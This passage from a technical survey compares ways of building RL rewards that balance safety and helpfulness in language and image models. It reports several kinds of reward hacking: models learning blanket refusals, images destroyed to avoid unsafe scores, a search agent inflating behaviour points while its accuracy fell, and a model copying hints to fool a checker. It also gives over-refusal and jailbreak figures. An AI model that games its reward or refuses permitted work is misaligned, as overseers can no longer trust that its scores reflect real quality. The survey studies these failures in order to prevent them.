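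$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safe}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. The program then rescales the result, which doesn't change the ranking.

On untagged prompts, the switch works like a gate, except that an answer that fails gets its own safety score, which is below 0.15. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would therefore rank below a failed answer with a safety score of 0.14. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers.

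On tagged prompts, where a model is most likely to refuse, the switch drops the helpfulness score. If a refusal scores 0.98 for safety and the overview of car theft scores 0.90, training favours the refusal, however helpful the overview is.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI's later method keeps both scores on risky prompts. Its earlier models, such as o3, had learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this goes wrong. o3 fully answered a prompt that asked in dry technical language how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused one that asked for the same information more bluntly.

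The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is now the safety score and $h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy gets $s = 0$, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A completely unhelpful answer also earns nothing, even if it is perfectly safe.

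The helpfulness score rewards both doing what the user asked and what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness, such as clearly explaining why the model won't answer or offering a relevant, safe alternative. A good refusal can therefore earn a high reward on a prompt that has no safe direct answer. This breaks the tie between refusals and harmful answers, while a bare refusal still earns less than one that includes an explanation or alternative.

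The product is a strict gate only for serious violations. Minor or borderline ones get a safety score between 0 and 1, which reduces the reward without eliminating it. An answer with $s = 0.7$ and $h = 0.9$ gets a reward of 0.63, more than a fully compliant answer with $h = 0.6$. A developer who considers even small violations unacceptable would have to round those safety scores down to 0.

Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training in two ways. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, differing only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although these models differ in many other respects. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

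In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless or malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

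The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the grading scale. A hard refusal scores 1 by definition, general safety advice scores 2, and a concrete alternative that serves the user's goal scores 3. A model that starts adding advice to its bare refusals will gain about a point whether or not users value the advice.

But human reviewers seemed to value it. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names. The table shows the share of answers they rated safe or borderline safe, and how often they found each model's answer the more helpful of the two.

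| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became less serious. Among the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

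This is fairly strong evidence that safe-completion training works better than refusal training. It is weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the two controlled models differed in their training examples as well as their reward, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that added the scores.

### Requiring the model to identify the threat

Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) compared gated and ungated rewards in *AUDITPLAN*. They worked with small open language models and tried a different way to stop blanket refusals, rewarding a safe answer only if the model had first recognised the kind of request.

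The model writes a short plan before each answer, which the user doesn't see. The plan labels the prompt as harmless, as an attempt to get harmful help (a "jailbreak"), or as an attempt to extract the model's hidden instructions. It then states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. During training, a program compares the plan with the prompt's true label and gives a base reward:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
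|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

A model that treats a harmless question as an attack and refuses it loses 0.5, so it no longer benefits from refusing everything. The program then adds five weighted scores, for safety, leaks, the plan, usefulness and format. The reward therefore combines a gate with a weighted sum, and an answer that fails the gate can still gain reward from the other scores.

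In the table, a model that mistakes an attack for a harmless request and complies gets 0, while one that makes the same mistake but refuses gets −0.5. This conflicts with the ranking Jampani and colleagues say they intended, in which every safe answer scores above every unsafe one. The added safety score can restore that order only if its weight is large enough to cover the difference.

They tested the gate on Qwen2.5-3B with 300 prompts of each kind. They also trained a version without the gate, using only the weighted sum, which still included a score for the plan. A third version wrote no plan and learned only from its answers.

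| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Leaks of hidden instructions | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.0% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Examples only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Examples, then answers only | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Examples, then weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Examples, then gate | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The version trained only on its answers shows how refusing can be an easy way to pass. Reinforcement learning made it harder to attack but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. With the gate, successful jailbreaks and needless refusals both fell. Successful jailbreaks were about twice as common without it, and needless refusals were more than five times as common.

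The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The figures for the gate are averages over three training runs, while those for the weighted sum have no reported spread. Jampani and colleagues also used the same judge prompt and thresholds in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. But the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact gate values. The gate produced fewer needless refusals than the weighted sum in all six variations, and fewer successful jailbreaks in five.

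The gate also needs training prompts with reliable labels. Many real requests don't fit clearly into one of three categories, and a wrong label would penalise the model for classifying the prompt correctly. Even after training, the category in the model's plan was correct only 72% of the time.

### Unsafe images

An image generator can easily pass a safety check by producing blank pictures, ruined pictures or pictures that ignore the prompt. Three studies use reinforcement learning to make Stable Diffusion models safer, and none of them uses a gate. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the generator. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small controller that adjusts the image as it forms. *Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trains a controller, but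 to prevent near-copies of training images, which may be private or under copyright.

The table gives the main result of each study. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values are better. FID values aren't comparable across rows because the studies used different test prompts.

| Study | How safety enters the reward | Unsafe outputs, before and after | FID, before and after |
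|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Added term | 48.9% → 18.1% | 37.4 → 52.3 |
| Han and Lee | Added terms | 41% → 21% | 14.4 → 15.8 |
| Karnik and colleagues | Average limit | Similarity to training image, 0.64 → 0.23 | 42.1 → 31.6 |

#### Steering the reward

Kumar and colleagues train with GRPO and use no separate safety classifier. They score images with HPSv2, a version of the HPS preference network from the earlier pilot runs. HPSv2 turns an image and a prompt into unit vectors $z_I$ and $z_T$, and the normal reward is their dot product, $z_I \cdot z_T$, which measures how closely they align. On an unsafe prompt, this reward would favor drawing what the prompt describes.

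To avoid that, they average the vectors of some safe descriptions and of some unsafe ones, and take the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. Call it $v$, also with length 1. A prompt counts as unsafe if its vector points away from $v$, and the program then shifts the prompt's vector towards safety before comparing it with the image:

$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

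The denominator is the same for every image of a given prompt, so it cancels when GRPO normalises the rewards, leaving $z_I \cdot z_T + 0.5\, z_I \cdot v$. The reward is therefore effectively a weighted sum of a prompt-matching score and a safety score, with the safety score at half the weight. A close enough match to an unsafe prompt can still offset an image's low safety score. A blank image should score badly because it matches little of the prompt.

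Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones about counts, colours and positions. They tested it on I2P, 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The trained model's overall rate of inappropriate images was 18.1% across seven kinds of content, including violence and self-harm, although the unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. The rate for CASTEER, the best of the older methods with results for all seven, was 25.6%.

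No single version did best on every measure. The version with the 18.1% rate produced 31 detections of exposed body parts, down from 646 before training. Another version, which had only unsafe descriptions to steer away from, cut the detections to 15, but its overall rate of inappropriate images was 33.4%. SAeUron, the older method that did best on nudity, had 18.

The loss in image quality is hard to judge. FID rose by 15 points, whereas UCE, an older method that edits the model's weights directly, left it almost unchanged. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on the model's own images, which moves its outputs away from the photographs used for comparison. The model's GenEval score rose from 42% to 48%, but its training prompts resembled those in the benchmark. When trained on only the nudity prompts, the model scored 44%.

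They also trained a version without a usefulness score. For this version, they used only unsafe prompts, and the reward was the negative of how well the image matched the prompt. In the table, the unsafe score is a nudity detector's average score for images generated from prompts for nudity, and the last column measures how well the images match their prompts.

| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | Match with prompt |
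|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.99 | 90.9 | 27.1 |
| Penalty only | 0.018 | 167.5 | 23.3 |
| Steered reward | 0.002 | 98.5 | 28.7 |

The penalty removed nearly all the nudity by wrecking the images. Judged only by its unsafe score, this version would look like a success. The steered reward produced even safer images with far less damage, though it also benefited from harmless training prompts.

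Steering can also fail. When Kumar and colleagues used a more varied set of safety descriptions as fixed targets, the GenEval score collapsed to 10.8%. Apparently, an image can earn a good reward by resembling a generic description of safety, even if it doesn't contain what the user asked for.

#### Steering a frozen generator

Han and Lee's controller acts every few steps while the image forms. A small network estimates from the unfinished image how unsafe the result will be. The controller then removes none, some or all of the part of the generator's next step that points towards unsafe content.

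At each of these points, the controller earns a reward for lowering the estimated risk and pays for intervening strongly or for changing the image a lot. The finished image $x$ for prompt $c$ earns

$$\lambda_a A(x) - \lambda_u U(x) + \lambda_v S(x, c)$$

where $A$ is an aesthetic score, $U$ is the unsafe score and $S$ measures the match with the prompt. Every term is weighted, so none of them acts as a gate. The aesthetic and prompt scores make it costly for the controller to ruin an image or leave it blank.

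On ordinary I2P prompts, the method and SAFREE, an existing method that needs no training, both reduced the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 41% to 21%. On prompts that attack programs had reworded to get past safety checks, the method produced 17% unsafe images, compared with 20% for SAFREE and 49% for the unprotected model. It also damaged image quality less, with an FID of 15.8 compared with 17.1 for SAFREE.

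These unsafe rates come from the same detectors that supplied the training reward, so they may be a little low. Han and Lee also ran a harder test in which an attacker tampered with the unfinished image. Q16, a detector not used in training, flagged 28% to 35% of the results as unsafe, depending on how much the attacker knew about the defence.

The reward for the finished image was fairly clearly useful. Without it, FID worsened from 15.8 to 18.4 and images matched their prompts less well, while the unsafe rate on ordinary prompts rose only from 19% to 22%. (The 19% comes from a separate results table and differs slightly from the 21% above.) The comparison doesn't fully isolate the reward's effect, because removing it also removed the penalty on the finished image's unsafe score.

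#### Limiting memorised images

Karnik and colleagues reward their controller only for how well the finished image matches the prompt, and limit memorisation with a separate constraint. When a generator is about to reproduce a training image, the caption tends to have an unusually large effect on its predictions. A threshold on the size of this effect identified memorised images with 89.5% accuracy. The safety margin at each step is how far the effect falls below the threshold, and a network learns to predict roughly the lowest margin over the remaining steps. The constraint is that these predictions must average at least 0, and training enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier.

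Because the method takes the lowest margin across the steps of an image, a safe step can't make up for a dangerous one. It still averages over images, though, so safe images for some prompts can make up for unsafe images for others, the weakness of average limits described earlier. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee for any single prompt.

Karnik and colleagues tested their constrained controller on 430 captions that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce known training images. Similarity to the original fell to 0.23, compared with 0.38 to 0.42 for three older methods with about the same image quality. When they removed the constraint and trained on prompt match alone, similarity was 0.50. A copied image usually matches its caption very well, so rewarding prompt match alone does little to discourage copying.

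A fourth older method, by Jain and colleagues, had a lower similarity of 0.18, but it achieved this much as a blank output would. It turns off the caption's influence for part of the generation process, and its images for different captions looked alike. Its FID was 64, worse than the unprotected model's 42.

The new method's side effects depend on the prompt. On 1,000 ordinary captions, quality and prompt match hardly changed. On 3,000 memorised captions that the controller hadn't seen in training, similarity to the originals fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but FID rose from 22.0 to 26.8 and the caption-match score fell from 0.30 to 0.25. Some of that drop is expected, since copies inflate the original score. But Karnik and colleagues also found images that strayed from the caption, which they attribute to the small number of captions available for training.

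## Keeping a learning signal when most outputs fail

A gate can steer a model towards good outputs only if some of the model's outputs pass. On a hard prompt, or with strict critics, every output in a group may fail, and a method that learns by comparing outputs then has no passing output to compare with the failures.

### When every output fails

If all $G$ outputs for a prompt fail, a gate gives them all the same reward. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these rewards.

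Let the pass rate $p$ be the chance that any one output passes every critic. Each output fails with probability $1-p$, so if the outputs are independent, the chance that the whole group fails is

$$(1-p)^G$$

For groups of 24 images, the size Ban and colleagues used, the chance that no image passes is 0.5% at a pass rate of 20% and 62% at a pass rate of 2%. At pass rates below about 2.8%, most groups contain no passing image.

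An average pass rate can hide the problem because prompts differ. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 2% and the other half 38%, the average is 20%, but about 31% of groups fail completely. Developers should therefore measure the pass rate for each prompt.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps because the model could never do the task. The run used a yes-or-no reward and no gate, but the arithmetic is the same when every output in a group fails a gate. But a run in which many groups give no learning signal isn't necessarily broken. Verma almost stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of the steps showed no reward, yet the model was learning steadily from the rest. The average reward doesn't distinguish these cases very well, so Verma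 recommends logging the share of groups in which every output fails.

Ordinary training can be slow to reduce this share. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted the mathematics problems on which two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model earned no reward. On the MATH problem set, one pass of GRPO training reduced the share from 46% to 40% for the smaller model and from 42% to 39% for the larger. On a harder set, it fell from 83% to 78% for the smaller model and from 79% to 78% for the larger. They also point out that a KL penalty still applies when no output earns a reward. With no other training signal on those prompts, the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, which can undo progress on them.

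A partial gate can leave a learning signal even when every output in a group fails. Arena's veto cancels only the preference credit, so a group of images with garbled lettering can still train the model to include the requested objects. However, training may also reinforce an image with garbled lettering.

### Several gates at once

An output has to pass every critic, so critics that don't look especially strict individually can together reject most outputs. If five independent critics each pass 80% of a model's images, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, pass all five. If each passes 50%, only 3% pass all five, and 47% of 24-image groups contain no passing image.

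Real critics are seldom independent. The combined pass rate of the five critics that each pass 80% of images can range from 80%, if they all reject the same images, to zero, if no two reject the same image. To measure the actual rate, the developer has to run all the critics on the same sample and count the images that pass every one.

### When a single output passes

At low pass rates, many of the groups that do affect training contain exactly one output that passes. Suppose it has a positive score $s$ and the other $G-1$ outputs get 0. The mean is $s/G$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the passing output's advantage is

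$$A = \frac{s - s/G}{s\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

When only one image in a group of 24 passes, its score cancels out of the advantage. The image gets +4.8, the maximum for a group of that size, whether the judge gave it 0.1 or 0.9. If the image was poor, the model cannot learn that from this group.

The judge's scores affect the advantages again when a second image in the group passes. If two images pass with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, their advantages are +4.77 and +0.32. But at a pass rate of 2%, about 30% of groups have a single passing image and only 8% have two or more. So in nearly four-fifths of the groups that provide a learning signal, the advantages don't depend on the judge's quality score.

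The critic's mistakes make this worse. Suppose only 1% of a model's images are sound, and the critic, at the strict threshold described earlier, passes 5% of defective images and rejects 20% of sound ones. Of 10,000 images, 80 sound ones and 495 defective ones would pass. A lone passing image would be defective about 86% of the time, and training would reinforce it as strongly as the method allows.

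The score cancels only because GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, so a small change partly fixes the problem. If the program instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Ban and colleagues do, or skips the division, an image that scores 0.1 gets a ninth of the advantage of one that scores 0.9. This helps with poor images but not with false passes, which often have high scores.

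### Evidence that strict thresholds can starve training

A strict rule that fails the typical output can lower a model's performance. In the study of length inflation discussed earlier, Li and colleagues tried to shorten language models' answers and compared ordinary GRPO with a method that cuts solutions off at a fixed length, so that an unfinished solution earns no reward. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, GRPO scored 41.0, while the cut-off versions scored 32.5 with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and 34.8 with a limit of about 8,000. GRPO's solutions to these problems averaged about 12,900 tokens, so both limits ruled out most of the solutions a model would normally write. On an easier set, where GRPO's solutions averaged 5,800 tokens, all three scored between 86 and 88.

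The paper's own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls smoothly as an answer gets longer relative to the others in its group. It scored 44.0 on the contest problems and shortened the solutions by a third, to about 8,800 tokens, without the loss of accuracy. The comparison isn't purely between hard and gradual rules, though, because the gradual rule, unlike the cut-offs, also adapts to each problem.

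Li and colleagues also tested threshold gates in chat training, where a preference judge gives a graded score. A length penalty applied only to answers that scored above a threshold. Every threshold they tried did worse than ordinary GRPO and made the answers too short, while the smooth factor matched GRPO. They attribute the poor results to the sudden jump at the threshold.

This second result is weak evidence against artifact gates, because the reward drops when an answer improves past the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, for example, improving an answer from 0.48 to 0.52 lowers its reward to 0.42. With a gate that withholds credit from defective outputs, the reward rises when an output crosses the threshold.

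*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem in a generator of simulated traffic. The model is trained on recorded driving, with labels for how safely each vehicle behaved, so that users can request safer driving. At first, a vehicle got a safety label only if it came within 5 metres of another or within 6 seconds of a collision. Most vehicles never did, so the training data contained almost no safety signal. Requesting safer driving improved the safety score by 0.21 ± 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

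Lu and colleagues then labelled every vehicle and made the weight of each risk shrink smoothly with distance and time:

$$e^{-\text{distance}/2}\; e^{-\text{time}/3}$$

A vehicle 2 metres and 3 seconds from a collision gets a weight of 14%, and one at the edge of both old thresholds gets about 1%. The safety improvement rose to 0.66 ± 0.10, while the accuracy of the predicted paths stayed the same. Lu and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different sets of vehicles and aren't directly comparable. Their model learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the threshold decided which examples carried a label, not which outputs earned credit. The study shows that a strict threshold can remove most of a training signal, but it doesn't show what an artifact gate would do.

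Verma's search agent, a language model that looks up facts before answering, is a case in favour of gating. At one stage, its reward added points for behaviours such as using the retrieved text to points for a correct answer. By step 1,000 the reward had climbed to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. After the run collapsed, Verma doubled the maximum answer length, and it collapsed again. The exploitation stopped when the behaviour points depended on correctness:

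$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

Here $F$ measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, $B$ is the total for behaviour, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before. The gate factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. It rises gradually with $F$, but if $F$ is 0 for every answer in a group, every reward is still 0 and the behaviour points have no effect.

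Hard gates don't always remove the learning signal. The earlier Qwen experiments used a strict correctness gate, and the models trained well even though they initially solved only 14% and 8% of the held-out problems within four attempts. The risk of losing the signal seems to depend much more on how many outputs pass than on whether the gate is hard.

### Warming up the model first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces some of the time. If almost nothing passes, a developer can first train the model on examples of good outputs, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Too much SFT can make the model's outputs so similar that they all pass or fail together.

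Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measured this drawback in models that write code. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.) They warmed up Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with 1 to 5.8 passes over the same examples, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of 8. The longest warm-up raised the pass rate before GRPO from 15% to 19%, the highest of any version. But the best chance of solving a problem within ten attempts during GRPO fell from 81% to 48%, the worst result among the versions.

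In one run, the pass rate of the version with the longest warm-up fell from 8.5% to 2% during GRPO. Aphale and Liu calculate that below 8.3%, most groups of 8 have identical rewards, so at 2% the model had lost most of its learning signal. Neither a KL penalty nor a change to the warm-up that discourages overconfidence fixed the problem.

The size of the harm is uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the gap after GRPO was much smaller, with 60% for the shortest warm-up and 55% for the longest. A longer warm-up did no such harm to a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with pass rates of 35% to 41%. It seems sensible to stop the warm-up once enough outputs pass, and to check that outputs for the same prompt still differ. For an image generator, this check would mean comparing images made from different random seeds.

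### Drawing more outputs

A program can also discard groups that give no learning signal and generate replacements. If a fraction $p_0$ of groups give no signal, it has to generate $1/(1-p_0)$ times as many groups. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of problems gave no signal when they trained two language models on mathematics. Replacing those groups would require at least 1.5 times as much generation. With a pass rate of 2% and groups of 24 images, the factor is 2.6.

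One alternative draws extra answers only for problems where the first eight are all wrong. It draws two more at a time until one is right or the budget runs out. If it finds a right answer, it trains on that answer and one wrong one. This raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by 26%. The complete method also discards many of the wrong answers to other problems. It cut total computation by almost half compared with GRPO at 16 answers per problem, with similar or slightly better accuracy.

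Drawing outputs until one passes works well when the checker is almost never wrong, as in mathematics. With an artifact critic, it can also turn up images that the critic passes by mistake. If the model can't make a sound image for a prompt, any image that passes is a false pass. Limiting the extra draws reduces the damage, and a second critic could check any image that passes only after many attempts.

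Some groups fail even after the extra draws. For these, Zhang and colleagues replace the observed success rate with a cautious estimate:

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

where $c$ is the number of right answers among $n$. With none right out of eight, the estimate is 0.1 instead of 0. Each failed answer is then worse than expected and gets a negative advantage. Training moves the model away from everything it tried, but nothing in the group indicates what would be better. An image generator might respond with different defects.

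### Making the gate gradual

If the critic gives a score, the developer can start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as the model improves. The closest evidence comes from Verma, whose model failed to learn at first but began to learn once it started on an easier task and moved to harder ones. Verma changed the task rather than the threshold, so the result supports gradually increasing difficulty in general more than it supports gradually tightening a threshold.

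A lenient threshold gives full credit to outputs with defects that the final gate will reject, and the model may keep producing them. In the earlier Lagrangian experiments on language models, removing the pressure that had caused a bad habit didn't undo the habit by the end of the run. A lenient start is especially hard to justify for unsafe content. Starting with easier prompts avoids this problem because the gate stays strict throughout, but the model doesn't train on the hardest prompts until later. Aphale and Liu similarly kept only problems that a partly trained model had solved between 1 and 14 times in 16 attempts.

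Another option is to multiply the judge's score by a continuous factor, such as the critic's estimated probability that the image is sound. Verma argues for a smooth gate partly because a sudden jump makes the reward hard to optimise. That argument is less convincing for GRPO, which uses only the reward's value, not its slope. A better reason to use a smooth gate is that it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

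The drawback is that a high score can again outweigh a defect, as it could with minor violations in OpenAI's safe-completions. A steeper factor makes this rarer but also shrinks the differences among failures. GRPO then magnifies whatever differences remain. This helps if the critic can tell which image is least defective, but it does harm if the differences are noise.

### A second signal for silent groups

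*VeriGate* keeps the strict reward and adds a second one that applies only when every answer in a group is wrong. For all other groups, the method is ordinary GRPO.

The second signal comes from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. The program credits a step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

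Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in answer $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps. The program then subtracts the group's average from each of these sums and divides by the group's standard deviation. A wrong answer can therefore still reinforce its better steps. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks improved by about 20% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 12% for the larger.

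The main risk is that the second signal dominates on the hardest problems, where it is least reliable. When Agrawal and colleagues checked this, the network's scores matched correctness reasonably well on a standard test set but much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions got low scores. They prove that a trick gains nothing if it raises every answer's summed step scores equally, because subtracting the average removes the increase. But a trick that appears in only some of the answers can still be rewarded. If step scores are positive, for example, a solution with more steps tends to have larger sums near its beginning.

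The same design could work with an artifact gate, preferably with a second signal that measures how close an image came to passing, such as the severity of its worst defect or the number of critics it satisfied. Using the judge's score instead would reinforce the highest-scoring defective image, which the gate is meant to prevent. Training would still make some defective images more likely, but only on prompts where no image passed, and the strict gate would apply as soon as one did.

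### Matching the remedy to the pass rate

The table gives the chance of each kind of group for 24 images per prompt. The author inferred the remedies from the arithmetic and the studies above, not from an experiment. The remedies assume that the critic makes some mistakes.

| Pass rate on a prompt | No image passes | Exactly one passes | Suggested remedy (author's inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% | 11% | Warm up the model or set the prompt aside; extra draws would find mostly false passes |
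| 2% | 62% | 30% | A short warm-up or easier prompts first, with a severity score for groups that fail completely |
| 5% | 29% | 37% | A limited number of extra draws; divide by the batch's standard deviation, not the group's |
| 10% | 8% | 21% | Keep the hard gate; divide by the batch's standard deviation |
| 20% | 0.5% | 3% | Keep the hard gate and watch for prompts with much lower pass rates |
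| 50% | Almost never | Almost never | Keep the hard gate; no remedy needed |

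## Checking that the gate holds as optimisation continues

A high pass rate gives the model plenty to learn from, but the passing outputs may still have defects. Every critic misses some defects, and the developer measures what share it misses, using outputs from an early version of the model. Training then changes the model's outputs. If the judge gives high scores to outputs with defects that the critic misses, those defects become more common and the early measurement is no longer accurate.

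### How false passes grow

Suppose 90% of a starting model's images are clean and receive a reward of 0.7. Another 9.5% have a defect that the critic catches, so the gate sets their reward to 0. The remaining 0.5% have a defect that the critic misses, and the judge overrates them at 0.9. The critic therefore misses one defective image in twenty, the same rate as the strict threshold in the earlier example.

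Under a KL penalty, the best policy weights each kind of image by its starting share times $e^{R/\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\text{undetected defects}}{\text{clean images}} = \frac{0.005}{0.9}\; e^{(0.9-0.7)/\beta}$$

| Policy | Clean | Undetected defects | Blocked defects | Defects that the critic misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 96% | 3.9% | 0.01% | 99.8% |
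| Best policy, $\beta = 0.04$ | 55% | 45% | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.8% | 99% | Almost none | Almost 100% |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the gate still reduces the total share of defective images from 10% to about 4%, but nearly all the remaining defects are ones the critic can't detect. Its false-pass rate has risen from 5% to 99.8%, even though the critic hasn't changed. At $\beta = 0.02$ almost every image is defective and still passes.

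This growth depends on the judge overrating images with undetected defects. If those images scored 0.7, as the clean ones do, the ratio between the two would be the same at every $\beta$. So a critic's average error rate matters less than whether it misses the defects that the judge overrates.

Longer training can have the same effect as a weaker penalty. In *CARE*, the method for training language models on checklists, Li and colleagues analyse a KL penalty that measures distance from the previous policy instead of the starting model. After $T$ ideal updates of size $\eta_t$, the policy is

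$$\pi_T(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t\, r_t(x)\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The sum of the step sizes takes the place of $1/\beta$. With steps of size 1, the model in the example would reach the 3.9% row after 10 updates and the 99% row after 50.

### When false passes earn no more than correct answers

In the example, undetected defects become more common because they score higher than clean images. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that false passes can take over even when they earn the same reward as correct answers.

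Moya and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, and an artificial task. The model had to use a table in the prompt to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, producing a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject.

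Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five training runs showed the same pattern, as did runs that started from a different mixture of examples. Each run used only 320 answers.

The researchers built this task to make cheating easy. They had taught the model to copy the hint, more than half of the passing answers were wrong at the start, and they used no KL penalty. A reasonably good artifact critic should start from a much better position, but the experiment shows how quickly a reward can stop tracking what it is supposed to measure.

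To explain the result, Moya and colleagues divide answers into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that pass ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. If $q$ is the share of passing answers that are wrong, then $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

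The term with $q$ is never negative. False passes contribute to each update in proportion to their share of passing answers, so an increase in that share can lead to further increases. The other term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour false passes over correct answers. It can also be negative enough that the share of false passes falls. The analysis assumes smooth training without random noise, and a checker that never rejects a correct answer.

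In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the share of passing answers that were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness rose throughout. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a gate will hold.

### Why training logs aren't enough

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, developers can't detect this problem from the logs alone. Two cases could have the same checker but differ in whether every passing answer is correct. The rewards would be the same in both, and so would the updates and the logs. An alarm based only on the logs would therefore go off equally often in each case.

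They also prove that no correction based only on the logs, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer false passes without also reducing correct answers. The proofs rule out only guarantees, so a sudden jump in the judge's score is still a good reason to inspect some outputs. But someone has to inspect them, which adds information the logs don't contain.

The study's proposed control uses audits, in which someone checks whether a passing answer is correct. The program uses the results to estimate which change to the model would make false passes more common, then adjusts the model in the opposite direction. The full method, called projected audit correction, first removes any part of this adjustment that would alter the overall pass rate. If the pass rate keeps rising as before while false passes fall, correct answers must increase.

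| Training | Passing answers audited | Correct | Passing but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
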